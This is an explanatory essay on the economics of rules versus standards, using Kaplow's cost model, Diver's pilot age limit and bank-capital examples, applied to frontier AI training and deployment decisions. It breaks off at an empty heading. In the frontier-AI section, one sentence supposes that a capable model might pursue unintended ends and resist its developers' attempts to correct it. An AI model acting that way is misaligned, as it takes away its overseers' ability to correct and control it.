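# The cost of writing a law and the cost of applying it: the economic choice between rules and standards, and its bearing on frontier AI decisions

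## Rules, standards and the costs of each

Law and economics is the branch of legal scholarship that studies the costs of laws and how they affect people's behaviour. One of its long-running questions is about the form of a law rather than its aim. A legislature that wants safer motorways can ban driving above 55 miles per hour, or it can ban driving at an excessive speed and leave the courts to decide what counts as excessive in each case. Lawyers call the first a rule and the second a standard.

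Economists distinguish rules from standards by when their content is decided. Lawmakers decide the content of a rule before people act, while an adjudicator (a judge, jury or agency official) decides the content of a standard afterwards, case by case. When lawmakers set a 55 mph limit, they weigh the time saved by faster driving against the crashes it causes, so a court only has to find how fast the car was going. Under a ban on excessive speed, the court has to weigh time against safety itself for the particular road and weather, and drivers have to guess in advance what it will decide.

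Kaplow (1997) points out in *General Characteristics of Rules* that the difference between rules and standards is a matter of degree. A law that bans the release of hazardous substances into the water supply, without further detail, is a standard. If the legislature adds a partial list of substances, or the criteria that courts must use, the law becomes more like a rule. The wording may not have to change, because the difference depends on how much people can find out in advance. If everyone knows that courts will rely on a recent government study of how dangerous each substance is, factories can read the study too, and the law works almost as if the legislature had copied the results into the statute.

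Laws also drift from one form towards the other. *Behavioral Analysis and Legal Form* (Korobkin, 2000) gives the example of a speed limit that judges occasionally waive for a driver taking a sick friend to hospital. This limit is still a rule, though not a pure one. If judges excuse speeding often and unpredictably, the limit has become a standard. Standards usually become rules through precedent, meaning a decision that later courts follow. A requirement that landlords provide "habitable" apartments is at first a standard. Then one court holds that an apartment without heat is not habitable, and a later court relies on that holding instead of reconsidering the question. The law then contains a rule about heat, even if leaky roofs and insects remain open questions.

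How detailed a law is and whether it is a rule or a standard are separate matters. Kaplow's example of a complex rule is the tax code, which lawmakers write in advance and which is far more detailed than anything a jury would produce if asked what a taxpayer ought to pay. Standards can be rough in practice, since courts do not commission extensive expert studies to decide a small negligence case. This somewhat weakens the common complaint that rules are overinclusive (they catch harmless acts) or underinclusive (they miss harmful ones). Much of that complaint is about simple rules, and a lawmaker can often meet it by writing a more detailed rule, though the added detail has a cost.

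### Who pays

Promulgation cost is the cost of investigating, deciding and drafting a law before it takes effect. The legislature or agency, and ultimately the taxpayer, pays it once for each version of the law. It is higher for a rule than for a standard. Korobkin observes that someone setting a speed limit has to consider driving at 75 mph on a dry day, at the same speed in bad weather, at a higher speed in good weather, and so on through the likely cases. The drafter of a standard can postpone most of this work.

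The advice cost is what people governed by a law spend to learn how it will treat something they plan to do. Korobkin imagines a manufacturer that wants to dump a by-product in a landfill near some houses. If the law permits disposal "where reasonable", the manufacturer probably has to study the health risks, the neighbourhood and the price of the alternatives before it can predict what a court would decide. Looking up a rule normally costs less. But if "reasonable" just means what other firms in the trade do, finding that out may be easier than mastering a complicated rule.

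Kaplow's account of behaviour depends on the fact that many people choose not to buy legal advice. People who have not learned the law sometimes give up a harmless activity for fear of a penalty, and sometimes engage in a harmful one because they underestimate the risk. It is cheaper to find out what a rule requires, so more people do so and act on it. A rule can therefore guide behaviour better even where a court applying a standard would eventually draw finer distinctions, because distinctions that nobody could foresee did not influence what anyone did.

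Application cost is the cost of applying the law to one case. The public pays for the court or the regulator, and the parties pay for their own lawyers. An adjudicator applying a rule checks whether certain facts are present. Applying a standard also requires deciding what the facts mean in law, and usually means examining more of them.

Korobkin describes the public's share of the costs as front-loaded for rules and back-loaded for standards. Fon and Parisi, in *Codifications and the Optimal Specificity of Legal Rules*, compare lawmaking to a factory's fixed costs and adjudication to its variable costs. Just as an expensive machine is worth buying for a long production run, a careful rule is worth the effort of writing it when many people consult it and many courts apply it. Otherwise, it may not be.

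### Three steps, 1974 to 1992

The economic analysis of this choice goes back to Ehrlich and Posner's *An Economic Analysis of Legal Rulemaking* (1974). According to Fon and Parisi, they held that a legislature should decide how precisely to write a law by considering its total cost. They expected rules to be more common where the conduct being regulated is similar from case to case, and they noted that detailed rules go out of date sooner when circumstances change. Fon and Parisi later built this last point into a formal model, in which the best level of detail rises with the number of times courts apply the law and falls with the speed of change. If a field becomes busier and changes faster at the same time, these effects work in opposite directions, and the model can't be used to say in general whether its laws should become more or less detailed.

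Diver applied the approach to government agencies in *The Optimal Precision of Administrative Rules*, nine years after Ehrlich and Posner. His running example was the American regulation that barred anyone from piloting a commercial airliner after their sixtieth birthday. He compared it with two alternatives: a ban on any pilot who "poses an unreasonable risk of an accident", and a set of tables combining age, flying hours, blood pressure, eyesight and other measurements. The age limit grounds pilots who are still safe. Examiners can disagree about what counts as an "unreasonable risk", and the tables are laborious to use.

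Diver divided the consequences of such choices into four kinds: how many people comply, how many cases have the wrong outcome, what the law costs to make, and what it costs to apply. He included the cost of reaching agreement, as well as research, in the cost of making a rule. A precise rule exposes disagreements, so a large, divided committee will tend to settle on vague words. He also distrusted general advice about precision, because the right amount depends on who writes the law, who enforces it and who has to obey it.

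Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, distinguishes rules from standards by whether the law's content is settled before or after people act. Earlier writers had tended to treat precision as a single quality, which confuses this timing with how detailed a law is. In Diver's pilot example, the age limit and the medical tables differ enormously in detail, but both are rules on Kaplow's definition because lawmakers settle them in advance. Only "unreasonable risk" leaves the content for later. Separating timing from detail lets one hold detail constant and ask whether it costs less to work out what the law requires before people act or after. Kaplow also takes full account of whether people inform themselves before they act, so the form of a law affects conduct as well as legal costs.

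Kaplow's best-known illustration is the disposal of hazardous chemicals. Dry cleaners and garages all get rid of much the same fluids, and most are small businesses that could not work out the environmental effects on their own. Even if they could, it would be wasteful for each of them to pay for the same study and for each enforcement proceeding to repeat it. It is better for a regulator to investigate once and publish the permitted methods of disposal. But if only a few firms use a chemical, in settings that have little in common, a regulator writing the rule in advance would have to examine many situations, most of which will never arise. Kaplow thinks it may then be better to prohibit hazardous disposal in general terms and work out the details if a case comes up.

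The choice between a rule and a standard in this example depends on the frequency and heterogeneity of the conduct. Frequency is the number of acts alike enough to deserve the same legal treatment. Heterogeneity is the degree to which acts under one law differ in ways that ought to change the outcome. The example leaves out how much damage a single spill could do, an omission that seems harmless enough for dry-cleaning fluid.

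### Decisions at the frontier of AI

It is less obviously harmless for the most advanced AI systems. A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the most capable level, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. To train a model, engineers run enormous amounts of text and other data through a neural network, and an algorithm adjusts the network's internal numbers, called weights, to improve its output. A large training run can use many thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. Its size is usually given in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps that the chips carry out. Deployment means putting the model to use, either by offering it to the public or selected customers or by using it within the company, for example to write code for the next model.

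A frontier decision is a developer's choice to start, continue or resume a large training run, or to deploy the model inside or outside the company. Senior executives generally make these choices, with advice from the company's safety staff. Many developers publish a safety framework, a document that sets out which risks the company tests for and what it will do at each level of risk.

One of these choices could contribute to a catastrophe. A sufficiently capable model might give material help to someone building a biological weapon, or carry out cyberattacks on a scale that no human team could match. It might also pursue ends that its developers never intended and resist their attempts to correct it. Researchers disagree a good deal about how likely any of this is, but they have less reason to disagree about how hard some mistakes would be to reverse. Developers cannot fully predict a model's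 capabilities from the plan of its training run, so they commit to the run without some of the relevant information. If a company publishes a model's weights, or a thief copies them, nobody can get every copy back. A model kept in-house could still be stolen or do damage from inside the company.

At first sight, a frontier decision resembles the rare chemical. Few companies can make one, each new model has somewhat different abilities, and a legislature could spend years writing rules for situations that never occur. On a quick reading, Kaplow's model therefore supports a standard, such as a duty to take reasonable care, with the details worked out decision by decision. Diver's remarks about licensing also support a standard. He found that policymakers write vaguer criteria for granting licences than for prohibitions, and he thought this made sense because a licence often depends on a forecast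 about something large and complicated, which a simple test is likely to get wrong.

Kaplow gives one of the reasons for suspicion. His comparison focuses on courts that judge past conduct. He notes that the contrast between "before" and "after" may not matter when an official decides before the act goes ahead, as with a licence, because the applicant gets a definite answer in time either way. The remaining choice is whether to settle a question once for a whole class of cases or separately for each applicant.

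Eric Posner (1997) raised a more general difficulty in *Standards, Rules, and Social Norms*. To choose between a rule and a standard on grounds of cost, a legislature must estimate, among other things, what the rule would cost to write, what lawyers would charge, and how likely an accident is when people know the law and when they don't. A legislature that has done the research to make these estimates has probably learned enough to write the rule. Without that research, it is guessing, and it would need a further inquiry to find out whether guessing is good enough, and so on without end. Posner says that in practice legislatures and courts mostly imitate earlier law.

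He did not think this invalidated all economic analysis, and he granted that a model can usefully direct attention to things nobody can measure exactly. But the difficulty is acute for frontier AI. People usually want a standard there because nobody yet knows enough to write a good rule, and the same ignorance affects every number in the comparison used to justify the standard. Does the case for a standard still hold once someone has counted the decisions properly, asked how different they are, and estimated the harm from getting one wrong?

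## Kaplow's cost comparison, step by step

In the appendix to his 1992 article, Kaplow puts the argument about frequency into algebra. He considers n identical actors who each engage once in an activity that occasionally causes an accident. In the hazardous-chemical example, these are n firms, each with a batch of used solvent to get rid of. Each firm chooses how much to spend on care, x, and the more it spends, the lower the probability of an accident, p(x). An accident does harm worth h. Nobody knows h at the outset, but everyone has the same beliefs about what it might be.

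Kaplow assumes strict liability, under which a firm that causes an accident pays for the harm no matter how careful it was. No court has to decide whether the firm behaved reasonably, so the only open question is the size of h. With a rule, the legislature studies the solvent beforehand and publishes the figure. With a standard, the statute only requires firms to pay for the harm they cause, and a court works out the figure after an accident.

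The legislature first chooses a rule or a standard, and a rule costs k more to produce. Each firm then decides whether to pay for legal advice and how careful to be. Advice costs cᵣ under a rule, where a lawyer looks up the figure, and cₛ under a standard, where somebody has to study the solvent and predict what a court would find. Finally, some firms have accidents, and a court applies the law to each accident at a cost of eᵣ under a rule or eₛ under a standard. The extra cost of a standard is c = cₛ − cᵣ for advice and e = eₛ − eᵣ for applying the law in court.

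The better form of law is the one with the lower total cost of drafting, advice, care, accidents and courts. Much of that cost is the same under either form, so it cancels out. The remaining difference depends on whether the firms take advice, which depends on how much the advice is worth to them.

### What it is worth to know the law

A firm that has taken advice knows h and can match its care to the danger, while a firm that hasn't must set its care for the average danger and will usually take too much or too little. Kaplow uses I for the amount by which advice lowers the firm's expected costs, leaving out the price of the advice. A firm takes advice when I is greater than that price.

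An example with invented figures shows where I comes from. Suppose an accident with the solvent would cause either $500,000 or $4.5 million of harm, with equal probability, and a firm can dispose of the solvent in three ways.

| Method | Cost of care | Chance of accident | Expected total if h is $500,000 | Expected total if h is $4.5 million | Expected total if the firm doesn't know h |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
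| Ordinary waste | $0 | 2% | $10,000 | $90,000 | $50,000 |
| Sealed drums | $10,000 | 1% | $15,000 | $55,000 | $35,000 |
| Full treatment | $38,000 | 0% | $38,000 | $38,000 | $38,000 |

A firm that doesn't know h uses the drums, at an expected cost of $35,000. A firm that knows h instead puts the solvent in the ordinary waste if the harm is small and treats it fully if the harm is large. Before it learns h, its expected cost is the average of $10,000 and $38,000, or $24,000. Knowing the law is therefore worth $11,000 to each firm.

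The $11,000 is also a gain to society, because under strict liability the firm bears both the cost of care and the cost of the harm. In his 1997 encyclopedia entry, Kaplow makes the general point that if liability is strict and courts make no predictable errors, people have the right incentive to find out about the law. The legislature can let them decide whether advice is worth buying and count their gains and losses in the social total.

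### Three cases

In the rest of the example, a rule costs k = $1,000,000 more to write than a standard, a standard costs e = $50,000 more than a rule to apply to each accident, and the probability of an accident is p = 0.01. Looking up the rule costs each firm $1,000.

Suppose first that the possible values of h are so close together that knowing the true one would save a firm only $500. No firm will spend even $1,000 to look up a rule. The firms take the same care under either form of law and have the same accidents, about np of them. All the rule does is save e each time a court has to deal with one. So the rule costs more than the standard when

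k > npe.

The saving is $500 per act (1 per cent of $50,000), and the rule becomes cheaper above 2,000 acts. At that number, the courts can expect about 20 accidents. Posner says, in effect, that the legislature should not bother with the research if accidents are few and judges are good at evaluating them.

Now go back to the solvent in the table, for which I is $11,000, and suppose that advice about the standard costs $3,000. All the firms take advice under either form of law. They learn the same thing and behave in the same way, so accidents are again equal, but under the standard each firm has paid c, or $2,000, more to learn it. The rule costs more when

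k > nc + npe.

Here a rule saves $2,500 per act, and it becomes cheaper above 400 acts.

The most interesting case arises when advice about the standard costs more than it is worth, say $15,000. Firms will pay $1,000 to look up a rule but will not pay $15,000 to predict a court, so the form of the law changes what they do with the solvent. Under the rule each firm gains I and spends cᵣ. The number of accidents can change too, which is why the test needs separate probabilities for uninformed firms (pᵤ) and informed ones (pᵢ). The rule costs more when

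k > n(I − cᵣ) + n(pᵤeₛ − pᵢeᵣ).

In the example, the two probabilities happen to be equal. Uninformed firms all use drums, with a 1 per cent risk, while informed firms run a risk of either 2 per cent or zero, which averages 1 per cent. For each act, the rule saves $10,000 through better decisions and $500 in court, so it is cheaper than the standard from the ninety-sixth act onward.

| Who takes advice | Price of advice under rule and standard | Saving per act from a rule | Rule is cheaper |
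|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Both above I | $500 | above 2,000 acts |
| Everybody, under either form | $1,000 and $3,000 | $2,500 | above 400 acts |
| Everybody, but only under a rule | $1,000 and $15,000 | $10,500 | from 96 acts |

The probabilities need not be equal, and a rule can lead to more accidents than a standard. If the higher estimate of harm rises from $4.5 million to $6.5 million, drums cost a firm that doesn't know h $45,000 on average. Under the standard, the firm therefore pays $38,000 for full treatment, and there are no accidents. If the legislature instead publishes a rule and the solvent turns out to be the milder kind, firms use drums, which leads to accidents and lawsuits that the standard would have avoided. The rule is still the better law, because knowing h is now worth $14,000 to each firm, far more than the few hundred dollars the rule adds to the average cost of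 courts. The number of accidents or court cases is therefore a poor measure of which form of law works better.

### One ceiling on the cost of an unclear law

The three tests are more alike than they look, because a firm can always do without advice and lose I instead. An unclear law therefore never costs a firm more than I, however expensive lawyers are. With I at $11,000, the firm pays for advice about the standard when it costs $3,000 and goes without when it costs $15,000. If the price rises to $50,000, the firm still loses $11,000, and the rule is still cheaper once there are at least 96 acts.

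The same ceiling applies to rules, with worse consequences. If the legislature turns its study into a code so intricate that looking up the answer costs $12,000, firms will ignore the rule just as they ignored the standard. The rule then loses almost all of its advantage. It has to govern more than 2,000 acts to be worth writing, when 96 would have been enough if firms could consult it cheaply.

A regulator therefore also can't tell how well a standard is working from what firms spend on advice. Firms spend nothing both when knowing the law would help them little and when it would help them a great deal but costs too much. In the second case, each firm loses $11,000. Kaplow similarly remarks that heavy spending on compliance with detailed laws may be a good sign, because it can mean that many people have found the details worth learning.

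The tests can also allow for differences between firms. Some firms will ignore the law in any form, some will read a rule but not pay to have a standard interpreted, and some will take advice under either. Posner notes that the choice then depends on how many people belong to each group and what each group gains. For example, advice might still cost $1,000 under a rule and $15,000 under a standard, with 70 per cent of firms never taking it, 20 per cent taking it only under a rule, and 10 per cent taking it under both. If all three groups have an accident rate of 1 per cent, the rule saves $500 for each firm in the first group, $10,500 in the second and $14,500 in the third. The average saving is $3,900, so the rule is cheaper once there are at least 257 acts. The 30 per cent of firms that take advice under the rule account for more than nine-tenths of the saving.

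Kaplow's example of this pattern is a complicated set of rules about which roads lorries may use when they carry hazardous substances. Most drivers never carry these substances and never look at the rules. The few who carry them regularly learn the rules in detail, and those are the drivers whose routes matter. A law is therefore not necessarily too complicated just because most people don't know it.

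### Costs that never reach a court

Application costs arise only when there is an accident, whereas advice costs can arise with every act, so advice can decide the choice between a rule and a standard even if nobody ever brings a case. In this example, litigation costs barely affect the answer. If courts could apply a standard as cheaply as a rule, so that e is zero, the number of firms above which a rule is the better choice would rise from 400 to 500 for firms that take advice either way, and from 96 to just over 100 for firms that take advice only under a rule.

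Or suppose that 10,000 firms take advice about a standard, all learn that the solvent is dangerous, and all treat it so thoroughly that no accident occurs. The courts have no cases to decide, but the firms have paid $20 million more than they would have paid to look up the same answer in a rule, and the rule would have cost the legislature $1 million. A legislature that considered only its own budget and the courts' would overlook the firms' expense.

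A legislature needs to know I to tell which of the three tests applies. Posner points out that this means doing each firm's calculations for it, including how much an extra dollar of care reduces the risk. This is part of his broader objection that a legislature able to make the comparison already knows enough to write the rule.

The example suggests that Posner overstates the difficulty somewhat. To calculate I, the legislature has to know that the harm is either $500,000 or $4.5 million, but not which. The $1 million pays for finding that out. Often the legislature can choose without knowing I at all. With 40 acts expected, a standard is cheaper in all three cases, and with 50,000 a rule is. Doubling or halving k would not change either answer. Whether firms will take advice affects the choice only between about 100 and about 2,000 acts. Posner could rightly reply that somebody still has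 to judge whether a law is safely outside that range. But this is a much smaller guess than the one he describes, provided the legislature knows how to count the acts, which is harder than it sounds.

### Precedent and delay

Up to now, every court has had to work out h afresh, as though no earlier court had considered it. In practice courts follow precedent, so the first judgment turns the standard into a rule. Take the case in which all firms buy advice under either form of law, and let m be the number that act before the first judgment. Those m firms spend mc more on advice than they would have under a rule, and the first court spends e more. After that, everyone can look up the answer. Kaplow's test becomes

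k > mc + e.

With the figures above, the break-even point is 475 firms. If fewer than that act before the first judgment, the standard is cheaper. The total number of firms no longer matters, because those that act after the judgment don't affect the comparison.

How far this favours standards depends on how quickly a court rules. When one act in a hundred causes an accident, the first accident comes, on average, with the hundredth act. If a court ruled immediately, the standard would cost about $250,000 more than a rule in advice and court time, which is a quarter of what the rule costs to write. But if 500 firms dispose of solvent each year and a lawsuit lasts two years, another 1,000 will have acted before the judgment, and the extra cost of the standard rises to about $2.25 million. That figure leaves out firms that have accidents in the meantime and go to court without a precedent. If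 the question stayed open long enough for 1,000 such suits, the extra $50,000 in each would come to $50 million.

Waiting costs even more if firms don't take advice until there is a rule to look up. Each firm that acts before the judgment then loses $10,000, which lowers the break-even point to 95 firms. On average, slightly more firms than that will have acted by the time of the first accident, so even an instant judgment would tend to come too late.

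The figures also overstate the case for precedent because they assume that a court can discover for an extra $50,000 what a legislature would pay $1 million to discover. Kaplow observes in the encyclopedia entry that a court setting a precedent incurs the main expense of making a rule anyway. If the court investigates as thoroughly as the legislature would have, it will spend about as much, and the firms that acted in the meantime will have gone without guidance without any saving in return. If it spends only the $50,000, it will probably reach a worse answer that everyone will then follow.

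A standard still has one clear advantage, because the question may never come up. With 50 firms and a 1 per cent risk, there is about a 60 per cent chance that nobody has an accident and no court has to determine h. With 1,000 firms, the chance is less than one in 20,000. Putting off the investigation makes sense when there is a good chance of never having to do it, and this is the main argument for using standards for rare conduct.

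The other reason to wait is that more may be known later. Kaplow finds this a weak defence of how courts usually operate. Many precedents come years after lawyers first identified the question, he says, and judges often have little more information by then than they would have had at the start. In a lawsuit, the court learns about one accident, or perhaps a handful, when a study could have examined the problem directly. A legislature can also issue a rule now and amend it later. Kaplow doubts that heavily rule-bound fields such as tax and environmental regulation change more slowly than negligence law.

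If each amendment costs another $1 million, and firms take advice under either form of law, each new version has to govern more than 400 acts to pay for itself. A rule that governs 10,000 acts over its lifetime therefore saves money if the legislature writes it once, but loses money if the legislature has to write it 30 times.

### How much effort a decision deserves

The same kind of calculation determines how much to spend on getting the answer right. Suppose that further tests costing $100,000 would give a more accurate figure for h, and that firms acting on it would save an average of $200 each in care and accidents. The tests are worthwhile if more than 500 firms will use the result, so a legislature should pay for them if its law will apply to 5,000 firms but not if it will apply to 50.

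Kaplow concludes that lawmakers should put more effort into a law the more often people will act under it. A court should not put great effort into a dispute that matters only to the two sides, because nobody else will use its findings. But a court that is about to set a precedent is in the same position as a legislature, so it should put in more effort the more often people will act under that precedent.

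A firm defending itself in a lawsuit gains nothing from making things easier for later firms, so it will pay for what helps it win, not for tests that would benefit them. Kaplow thinks that litigants left to themselves often spend more on their cases than the added accuracy is worth to society. A trial can easily cost too much for settling one dispute and still involve too little research for a decision that thousands of other people will follow.

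### What the comparison takes for granted

Kaplow's tests can compare costs alone because he assumes the content of the law would be the same in either form. The legislature and the court would both find the true h, so the only question is which of them should do the work. He also assumes that adjudicators are unbiased, so the outcome doesn't depend on who decides, and that a firm pays damages equal to the harm it does. A firm that can't afford the damages has less reason to be careful, or to find out about the law, than is assumed in calculating I.

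Firms in the model also know what advice is worth before they get it, but real firms may misjudge its value. A firm that wrongly believes its solvent is nearly harmless won't spend $1,000 to look up a rule that would have saved it $11,000, and a legislature that relied on the third test would have written a rule that such firms never read. Firms in the model are also indifferent to uncertainty itself, since each one minimises its expected costs. The encyclopedia entry suggests that a fuller analysis of legal uncertainty would include the cost of bearing the risk, which would count against whichever form of law is harder to predict.

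Strict liability is a more awkward assumption, because many standards work differently. Under a negligence standard, a firm pays for the whole harm if it took less than reasonable care, but nothing if it took just enough. A firm that isn't sure where the line is therefore has a strong reason to do more than necessary, as a doctor might order needless tests for fear of a lawsuit. If the line is very uncertain, a firm may do too little instead. Kaplow credits Kahan with showing that these problems would not arise if a negligent firm paid only for the additional harm its negligence caused. Under ordinary negligence law they do arise, so a firm may be willing to pay more or less for advice than the advice is worth to society. A duty of reasonable care in frontier AI, as some have proposed, would be a negligence standard, so Kaplow's accounting does not apply to it unchanged.

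Assuming that the content is the same either way also rules out one of the better reasons for waiting: the regulator might learn something from what firms do in the meantime. Kotowski, Weisbach and Zeckhauser (2014) model this possibility in *Rules and Standards When Compliance Costs Are Private Information*. They keep the order of events in Kaplow's model, but each firm knows its own compliance costs and the regulator does not. The regulator's ignorance doesn't matter under strict liability, where a firm weighs the harm it would have to pay for against its own costs, but it does matter when the regulator has to prescribe the level of care.

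Their example is bank capital, the money from shareholders that absorbs a bank's losses before depositors or other creditors lose anything. More capital makes the whole banking system safer, but a bank gains nothing from that wider safety and so holds too little. The regulator must set one requirement, high or low, for all banks. A high level of capital costs less than the public benefit for some banks and more for others.

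Suppose a high level of capital brings a public benefit of $100 million per bank and costs a bank either $60 million or $180 million. If the regulator makes a rule, it must act on its best guess about the banks' costs, and it should require high capital only if it thinks more than two-thirds of them face the lower cost. If it uses a standard, it tells the banks to take due care, watches how much capital they choose, and then decides what to require. When there are many small banks, no single one can affect the outcome, and their choices give the regulator a better idea of their costs. But some banks guess wrongly, and either hold more capital than they needed to or have to raise more afterwards. Kotowski and colleagues find that a standard does better relative to a rule when the regulator is more uncertain about the cost of compliance and when banks can adjust cheaply.

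The result can be different with one large bank. Suppose holding high capital from the start would cost the bank $60 million, and switching to it later would cost an extra $50 million. If the bank starts with low capital, making it switch would cost $110 million for a benefit of $100 million, so a sensible regulator would not require it. The bank can foresee this, so it starts with low capital. A rule announced at the beginning would have produced a net benefit of $40 million.

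That conclusion depends on the regulator enforcing its rule even if the bank defies it and giving way would then leave everyone better off. Kotowski and colleagues assume the regulator would enforce the rule, because it may face consequences for not enforcing what it has announced. They also find that a standard can still be worth using when firms behave strategically, because even a calculated choice may reveal something about a firm's costs. They suggest that most real industries lie between the crowd of small banks and the single large one. Frontier AI, with its few large developers, is closer to the single bank.

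## What counts as frequent and what counts as alike

The break-even points in the solvent example are numbers of acts, so it matters which acts are counted together. Every firm in the example has the same fluid to dispose of, so n is the number of firms. Real statutes cover acts that differ, and n is then the number of acts sharing the features that determine the right legal treatment. A surgeon who leaves a swab inside a patient and a farmer who leaves a gate open may both be negligent, but studying operating theatres doesn't help a court decide a case about gates. Most kinds of negligence are rare, even though courts hear many negligence cases. Kaplow observes that some of these disputes involve situations that were unlikely, in advance, ever to arise.

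The opposite mistake is to assume that conduct is rare because few cases reach a judge. Suppose 50,000 firms each dispose of a solvent once, one disposal in a thousand causes an accident, and nine out of ten disputes settle. Courts will then decide about five cases. Someone who read only the law reports might think the question rarely arises, although all 50,000 firms had to answer it. Kaplow adds that there may also be few cases because nobody detects the harm, or because a clear rule has led almost everyone to comply.

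### A hundred possible acts

In a footnote to his 1992 article, Kaplow uses an example to separate how often acts happen from how alike they are. Imagine 100 possible acts, each with a 10 per cent chance of happening. If all 100 are alike, a lawmaker writing a rule has to make one decision, while adjudicators applying a standard make about ten, one for each act that happens. If all 100 are different, the rule takes 100 decisions, about 90 of them on acts that never happen, while the standard still takes about ten.

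About ten acts happen in both cases. When the acts are alike, the rule takes a tenth as much work as the standard, but when they differ, it takes ten times as much.

Most conduct lies between these extremes. The table divides the 100 possible acts into kinds of equal size and adds a column for courts that follow precedent, which make a fresh decision only for the first act of each kind.

| Number of kinds | Possible acts of each kind | Decisions under a rule | Under a standard without precedent | Under a standard with precedent |
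|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 1 | 10 | 1 |
| 5 | 20 | 5 | 10 | 4.4 |
| 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 6.5 |
| 20 | 5 | 20 | 10 | 8.2 |
| 100 | 1 | 100 | 10 | 10 |

Without precedent, the rule and the standard take equal work when there are ten kinds of act. With precedent, the standard never takes more decisions than the rule, because it leaves each question until a case raises it. With five kinds, it takes almost as many, since each kind has an 88 per cent chance of coming up. People who act before the first judgment also have no guidance. With 20 kinds, the standard spares the lawmaker about 12 questions that never come up.

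These counts of decisions help in choosing between a rule and a standard only so far as the decisions cost about the same. Kaplow remarks that a dozen recurrences may be enough to justify a rule. The solvent rule needed hundreds or thousands of acts because it was assumed to cost $1 million to write. For 12 acts, a rule can cost up to $30,000 more to write than a standard and still pay for itself if firms take advice under either form of law, or up to $126,000 more if they take advice only when there is a rule to look up. An agency that already knows the answer and only has to publish it could probably do so for less.

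### How fine a distinction is worth drawing

No two acts are identical, so somebody has to decide which differences to ignore. Suppose 800 firms each use one of two similar solvents, and a regulator can write a single rule for both. Studying the solvents separately and writing a rule for each would cost another $1 million. Separate rules are worthwhile if they save more than $1,250 per firm, on average, in the costs of care and accidents. If there are only 200 firms, they have to save more than $5,000 per firm. Two solvents that deserve separate rules in a large industry may count as alike in a small one, so frequency and heterogeneity are not quite independent measurements.

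In Kaplow's account, a law that imposes the same penalty for two pollutants sets it too low for the more harmful one and too high for the milder one. Separate penalties produce the saving by discouraging more of the harmful releases and no longer discouraging the tolerable ones, but only among firms that find out which pollutant they have. A firm with little to gain may drop the activity instead of checking, and a firm with a great deal to gain may go ahead regardless. The firms in between check and act on the answer.

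A firm can ignore a distinction that makes little difference to it, but a court has to draw the distinction in every case where the law requires it, even if nobody's conduct depended on it. So a detailed law may be worth its cost when few cases reach court, but not when many do.

### Detail and timing

Diver's age limit for pilots is a simple rule, and his medical tables are a complex one. Standards can also be simple or complex. "Unreasonable risk" is a simple standard if examiners look only at a pilot's last medical report, and a complex one if they hear expert evidence on reflexes, eyesight, experience and judgement.

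People who complain that rules are over- and underinclusive are usually comparing a simple rule with a complex standard, which differ in both detail and timing. The age limit grounds healthy pilots of 61 and lets unfit pilots of 58 keep flying, while a thorough examiner would tell them apart. In his 1992 article, Kaplow holds the detail constant by comparing a standard with its equivalent rule, which gives every pilot the result an examiner would have reached. If examiners always ground pilots who have had a heart attack or whose eyesight has fallen below a certain level, a lawmaker can write those criteria into the rule. The equivalent rule grounds the same people as the standard, so it is exactly as over- or underinclusive.

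The argument works best where the list of relevant facts is short. Ten measurements with three possible levels each give 59,049 combinations, and ruling on every one in advance would take a lawmaker far more work than a few hundred pilots would justify. An examiner has to consider only the combinations that turn up. Lawmakers can sometimes avoid this work by writing a points system, which needs just 30 numbers, but it gives the right answer only if the effects of the measurements can be added together. It would give wrong answers if, for example, high blood pressure were dangerous only in combination with certain other conditions.

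Lawmakers also can't write down a circumstance nobody has thought of. To that extent, the complaint about rules still holds despite Kaplow's argument, and it is strongest where conduct is new or varied.

Standards also produce mistakes. Diver distinguishes errors of misspecification, where the words of a law lead to the wrong result, from errors of misapplication, where the words are sound but officials misread them. Making a law more precise may replace misapplication with misspecification without reducing the number of mistakes. Examiners may interpret "unreasonable risk" differently even though the phrase seems to match the lawmaker's aim perfectly, so reading two laws isn't enough to tell which is more accurate.

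### Diver's three tests

Diver proposes judging a law's wording by its transparency, accessibility and congruence. A law is transparent if its words have a clear meaning that the people concerned agree on. It is accessible if they can apply it to a real situation without much effort, and congruent if it produces the results the lawmaker wanted.

Diver also describes an experiment that would measure all three qualities. Researchers would ask a random sample of the people governed by a law to apply it to hypothetical cases. The share of answers that agreed with one another would measure transparency, the share that agreed with the lawmaker's own answers would measure congruence, and the average time or money people spent reaching an answer would measure accessibility. He considered such figures expensive and imperfect substitutes for the qualities themselves, but the experiment shows how a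 law can score well on one quality and badly on another. A ban on pilots whose surnames end in a vowel would score perfectly for transparency, since everyone would give the same answer, but very badly for congruence.

The age limit falls short on congruence, the medical tables fall short on accessibility, and "unreasonable risk" falls short on transparency. That phrase would be as clear as the age limit if everyone in aviation understood it to mean "over 60". Adding exceptions doesn't remove the conflict between these qualities. An exception for "reasonably healthy" pilots is vague, while one for pilots who can lift 150 pounds and run five miles in 40 minutes is clear but has little to do with flying.

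Accessibility and transparency correspond roughly to the advice cost in Kaplow's model, and a lack of congruence is the same as over- and underinclusion. These tests apply to any wording, no matter who gives it content or when, so they can't settle the choice between a rule and a standard. They help identify what is wrong with a particular law.

The history of the real age limit shows how much that matters. When the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American aviation regulator, adopted the limit in 1959, it admitted that its data did not identify the age at which a pilot becomes dangerous. The pilots' union challenged the rule in court and lost. Individual pilots then asked for exemptions, and the FAA refused them all without a hearing. The union eventually persuaded Congress to order a medical study, and the panel found no convincing medical evidence for 60 or any other age. But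 it found no test that predicted a pilot's decline well enough to replace age, and recommended keeping the rule.

An examiner with the power to ground pilots who posed an unreasonable risk would not have had that test either. The age limit was overinclusive mainly because nobody knew how to do better, and moving the decision from the FAA's rule-makers to its examiners would not have changed that.

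Diver thought the FAA should keep the rule, though he found the choice difficult. By the early 1980s, between 500 and 1,000 pilots were reaching 60 every year, so the number of healthy pilots losing their jobs was growing. But individual screening would also have exposed more passengers to pilots with undetected problems. Since nobody could weigh these harms against each other, he argued, even a modest saving on hearings was enough reason to keep the age limit.

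This is a weak tiebreaker. According to the pilots' union, which had an interest in a high figure, training a replacement cost $250,000. For 500 to 1,000 pilots a year, that is $125 million to $250 million. Many of them would have retired within a few years anyway, so the rule mostly brought the expense forward, but it could still have been far more than the FAA saved on hearings. Diver's conclusion depends on the safety risk roughly offsetting this expense, which the panel's findings don't establish.

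### Splitting a law into parts

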